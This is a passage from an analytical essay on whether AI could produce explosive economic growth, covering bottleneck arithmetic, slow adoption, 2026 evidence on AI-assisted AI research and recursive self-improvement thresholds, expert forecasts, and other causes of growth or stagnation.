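Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI eliminates 90 of them. The job still takes ten hours, so output can rise at most tenfold, however many AI workers are available. Spread over thirty years, a tenfold rise is growth of 8% a year, which would be extraordinary, but that growth would then stop. If AI could do only half of the job, output would double, adding about 2.3% a year over the same period.

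This is a harsher assumption than the one in the model above, where enough machines can make up for a shortage of people. The two assumptions give very different results for MacAskill and Moorhouse's ten-millionfold increase. If a tenth of research work can't be sped up and nothing can replace it, research output rises only tenfold, far short of 600-fold. If research effort instead rises with AI labour to the power 0.4, it grows by

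(10⁷)^0.4 ≈ 630

which is just enough. So their forecast depends much less on how fast AI labour grows than on how well it can compensate for the parts of research that stay slow.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the slowest fields don't determine the average rate of progress. Drug trials might take as long as ever while mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced quickly. They add that AI researchers could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. These replies are good for technology but weaker for the economy. People want food, housing and nursing as well as software, so rapid progress in software can't fully make up for slow progress elsewhere.

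The objection that ideas are getting harder to find is less serious. In the model above, if ideas are harder to find, r is smaller, and growth takes off once machines do more than 1/(1 + r) of the work. Lowering r from 1/3 to 0.1 raises that threshold from 75% to 91% but does not remove it. In Roodman's model, growth can also accelerate even as the returns to research fall.

### How fast people adopt it

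Even if AI could do most human work, people would still have to adopt it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argue that adoption will be slow however quickly the technology improves. They distinguish four stages: developers improve a model, companies turn it into useful products, people learn to use those products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. The last stage often requires many people to agree, and better AI may not help much with that. American air traffic controllers, for example, still rely on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

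Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access with use. In the summer of 2025, almost a year after OpenAI added its more capable "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. Only about 12% of American doctors surveyed in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. In some fields, greater productivity may not benefit society. If lawyers on both sides use AI to write longer arguments, for example, neither gains an advantage.

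Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong for hospitals and courts, and weakest for the companies that build AI, which have strong reasons to use their own systems at once and don't need customers to agree. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defends the framework, but only "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

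Slow adoption is also a better argument against an explosion than against a transition. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan expected AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. American factories needed about forty years to make good use of electricity. If AI able to do most work arrived in the 2030s and spread at that pace, its main effects would still come within fifty years.

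### The evidence in late 2026

AI already does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's staff went from writing all the code themselves, to copying short snippets from chatbots, to having AI agents write entire files. Anthropic says its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude leads.

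AI agents did less well in an outside test. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave them research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

A large share of the work doesn't by itself show that AI research is feeding on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computers stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

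return to research × research effort gained per point of AI capability × points gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the effort spent improving it have both roughly tripled each year. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. The condition therefore holds if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

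Nobody has measured that effect directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 engineers at Anthropic said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which is below the 15% threshold. Reaching 15% would have required about a ninefold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were probably exaggerating even the fourfold one.

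The conclusion is fragile, though. In one estimate they cite, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the same 9% would be enough for AI progress to sustain itself. But workers surveyed by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over 16 points is only about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds.

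Two coauthors who work at METR (2026) describe the calibration in a research note as a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The effect of each point is probably rising, too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a similar test, a number that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones. Better-organised research can speed up progress without changing this number, so fast progress alone isn't evidence of a self-sustaining loop. A self-sustaining loop can also stop sustaining itself as research gets harder.

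AI progress also has a large outside source in the stock of AI chips, which has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. In 2021, Davidson considered the objection that no part of the economy was growing explosively. There is now a good case that AI companies are, since Cunningham and colleagues report that these companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. But new industries often grow very fast while they are small. A sector with sales of $100 billion that kept tripling every year would be as large as today's world economy in a little over six years, so either the sector's growth will slow or the world economy will change radically. Local opposition may slow the sector first. In the United States, at least 20 data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected.

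The wider economy shows much less effect from AI. Yotzov and colleagues (2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026).

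Software development shows that speeding up one task can raise output by much less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). We would expect this if testing, design and customers' attention were the bottlenecks.

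World output is still growing at about 3% a year. Under the worked model, even a large amount of automation should have barely affected growth so far, so the current rate is weak evidence for either side. It does show that any transition caused by AI is still at a very early stage.

### What forecasters are predicting

Forecasts of "advanced AI" are often about quite different events:

- Experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, took part in a METR study in August 2025. They considered the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The experts gave a median 20% chance that it would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the superforecasters 8%.
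- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI system that could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.
- In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus had a median date of October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must pass a long conversational test, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a model car.
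- The Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed. If so, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.
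- Ajeya Cotra, in a draft report that Davidson cites, forecast AI that makes the world economy grow by 20 to 30% a year. She gave it about a 50% chance by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

Only Cotra's forecast is directly about economic growth. She made it well before most of the recent progress in AI, and at the time Davidson's intuition was that her probabilities were high for such an extraordinary claim.

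The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives this century. Combining that date with the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though multiplying group medians isn't strictly valid. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert has been substantially underestimating progress.

Economists who forecast growth directly have expected its rate to change very little. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, they forecast on average that world income per person would grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, and they all thought growth was 90% likely to stay below 5%. But nobody had asked them about explosive growth or suggested AI as a possible cause, and they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

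### From AGI to faster growth

AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it could arrive without causing a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. The definition covers only non-physical work, and the AGI could be too expensive or too tightly regulated for most employers to use.

In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that Americans could do jobs accounting for 46% of wages entirely from home. If machines took over all of that work and none of the rest, their share of the total in the worked model would rise from 35% to about 65%, and long-run growth would be about 3.5% a year instead of 1.6%. That would be a large improvement, but much smaller than the change that industry brought.

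But if machines also did all the research, the same model would give growth of roughly 20% a year. Most AI research happens on computers, but much of medicine, chemistry and engineering needs laboratories, technicians and time. Growth may therefore depend more on how much research AI can take over than on how many office jobs it can do.

A forecaster also has to allow for the delay between AGI and faster growth. If AGI arrives in 2050, only about 26 of the fifty years remain for companies to build robots, laws to change and growth to speed up. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI arrives within the period, and a one-in-three chance that a great rise in growth follows in time if it does, should put the chance of a transition at 20%.

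### Causes other than AI

Few other technologies would remove the limit that labour sets. The world spends only around a tenth of its income on energy, so even if fusion made energy free, this would directly raise output by only about a tenth. Spread over fifty years, that would add about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, before counting any new uses. Genetic selection for intelligence might produce better researchers, but people born in 2035 would not begin their careers until about 2060. Higher birth rates would have the same delay.

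The closest alternative to AI is whole-brain emulation, a detailed computer copy of a person's brain that could do that person's work. Companies could copy these workers as easily as software, so emulation would drive growth in the same way as AI. But the technology is far behind AI, and developing it would probably require help from advanced AI.

### A transition downwards

The world economy could also move to much slower growth or shrink. Roodman considers human causes the most likely source of a large shock, because they can act within decades, and he lists climate change, nuclear winter and an engineered pandemic. A catastrophe would be a transition only if it permanently changed the trend of growth, which the Black Death didn't do. A nuclear war might kill far more people and still leave survivors with books, tools and good land, and their economy could grow quickly as they rebuilt.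 A lasting change would require losing something that growth depends on, such as a stable climate or the ability to maintain complex industries.

Falling population could slow growth without any disaster. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that modern growth is best explained by a rising number of researchers offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. If so, growth in income per person should slow as the population stops growing, and he calls stagnation "highly plausible". In the model above, too, long-run growth is a multiple of population growth as long as machines do less than 75% of the work, so it falls to zero if the population stops growing.

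This change would be gradual, and much of it may come more than fifty years from now. In 2024 the United Nations projected that world population would peak in the mid-2080s at about 10.3 billion. In 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation had projected a peak in 2064. Even after the peak, the number of researchers could keep rising for decades, because poorer countries still train only a small share of their people to do research.
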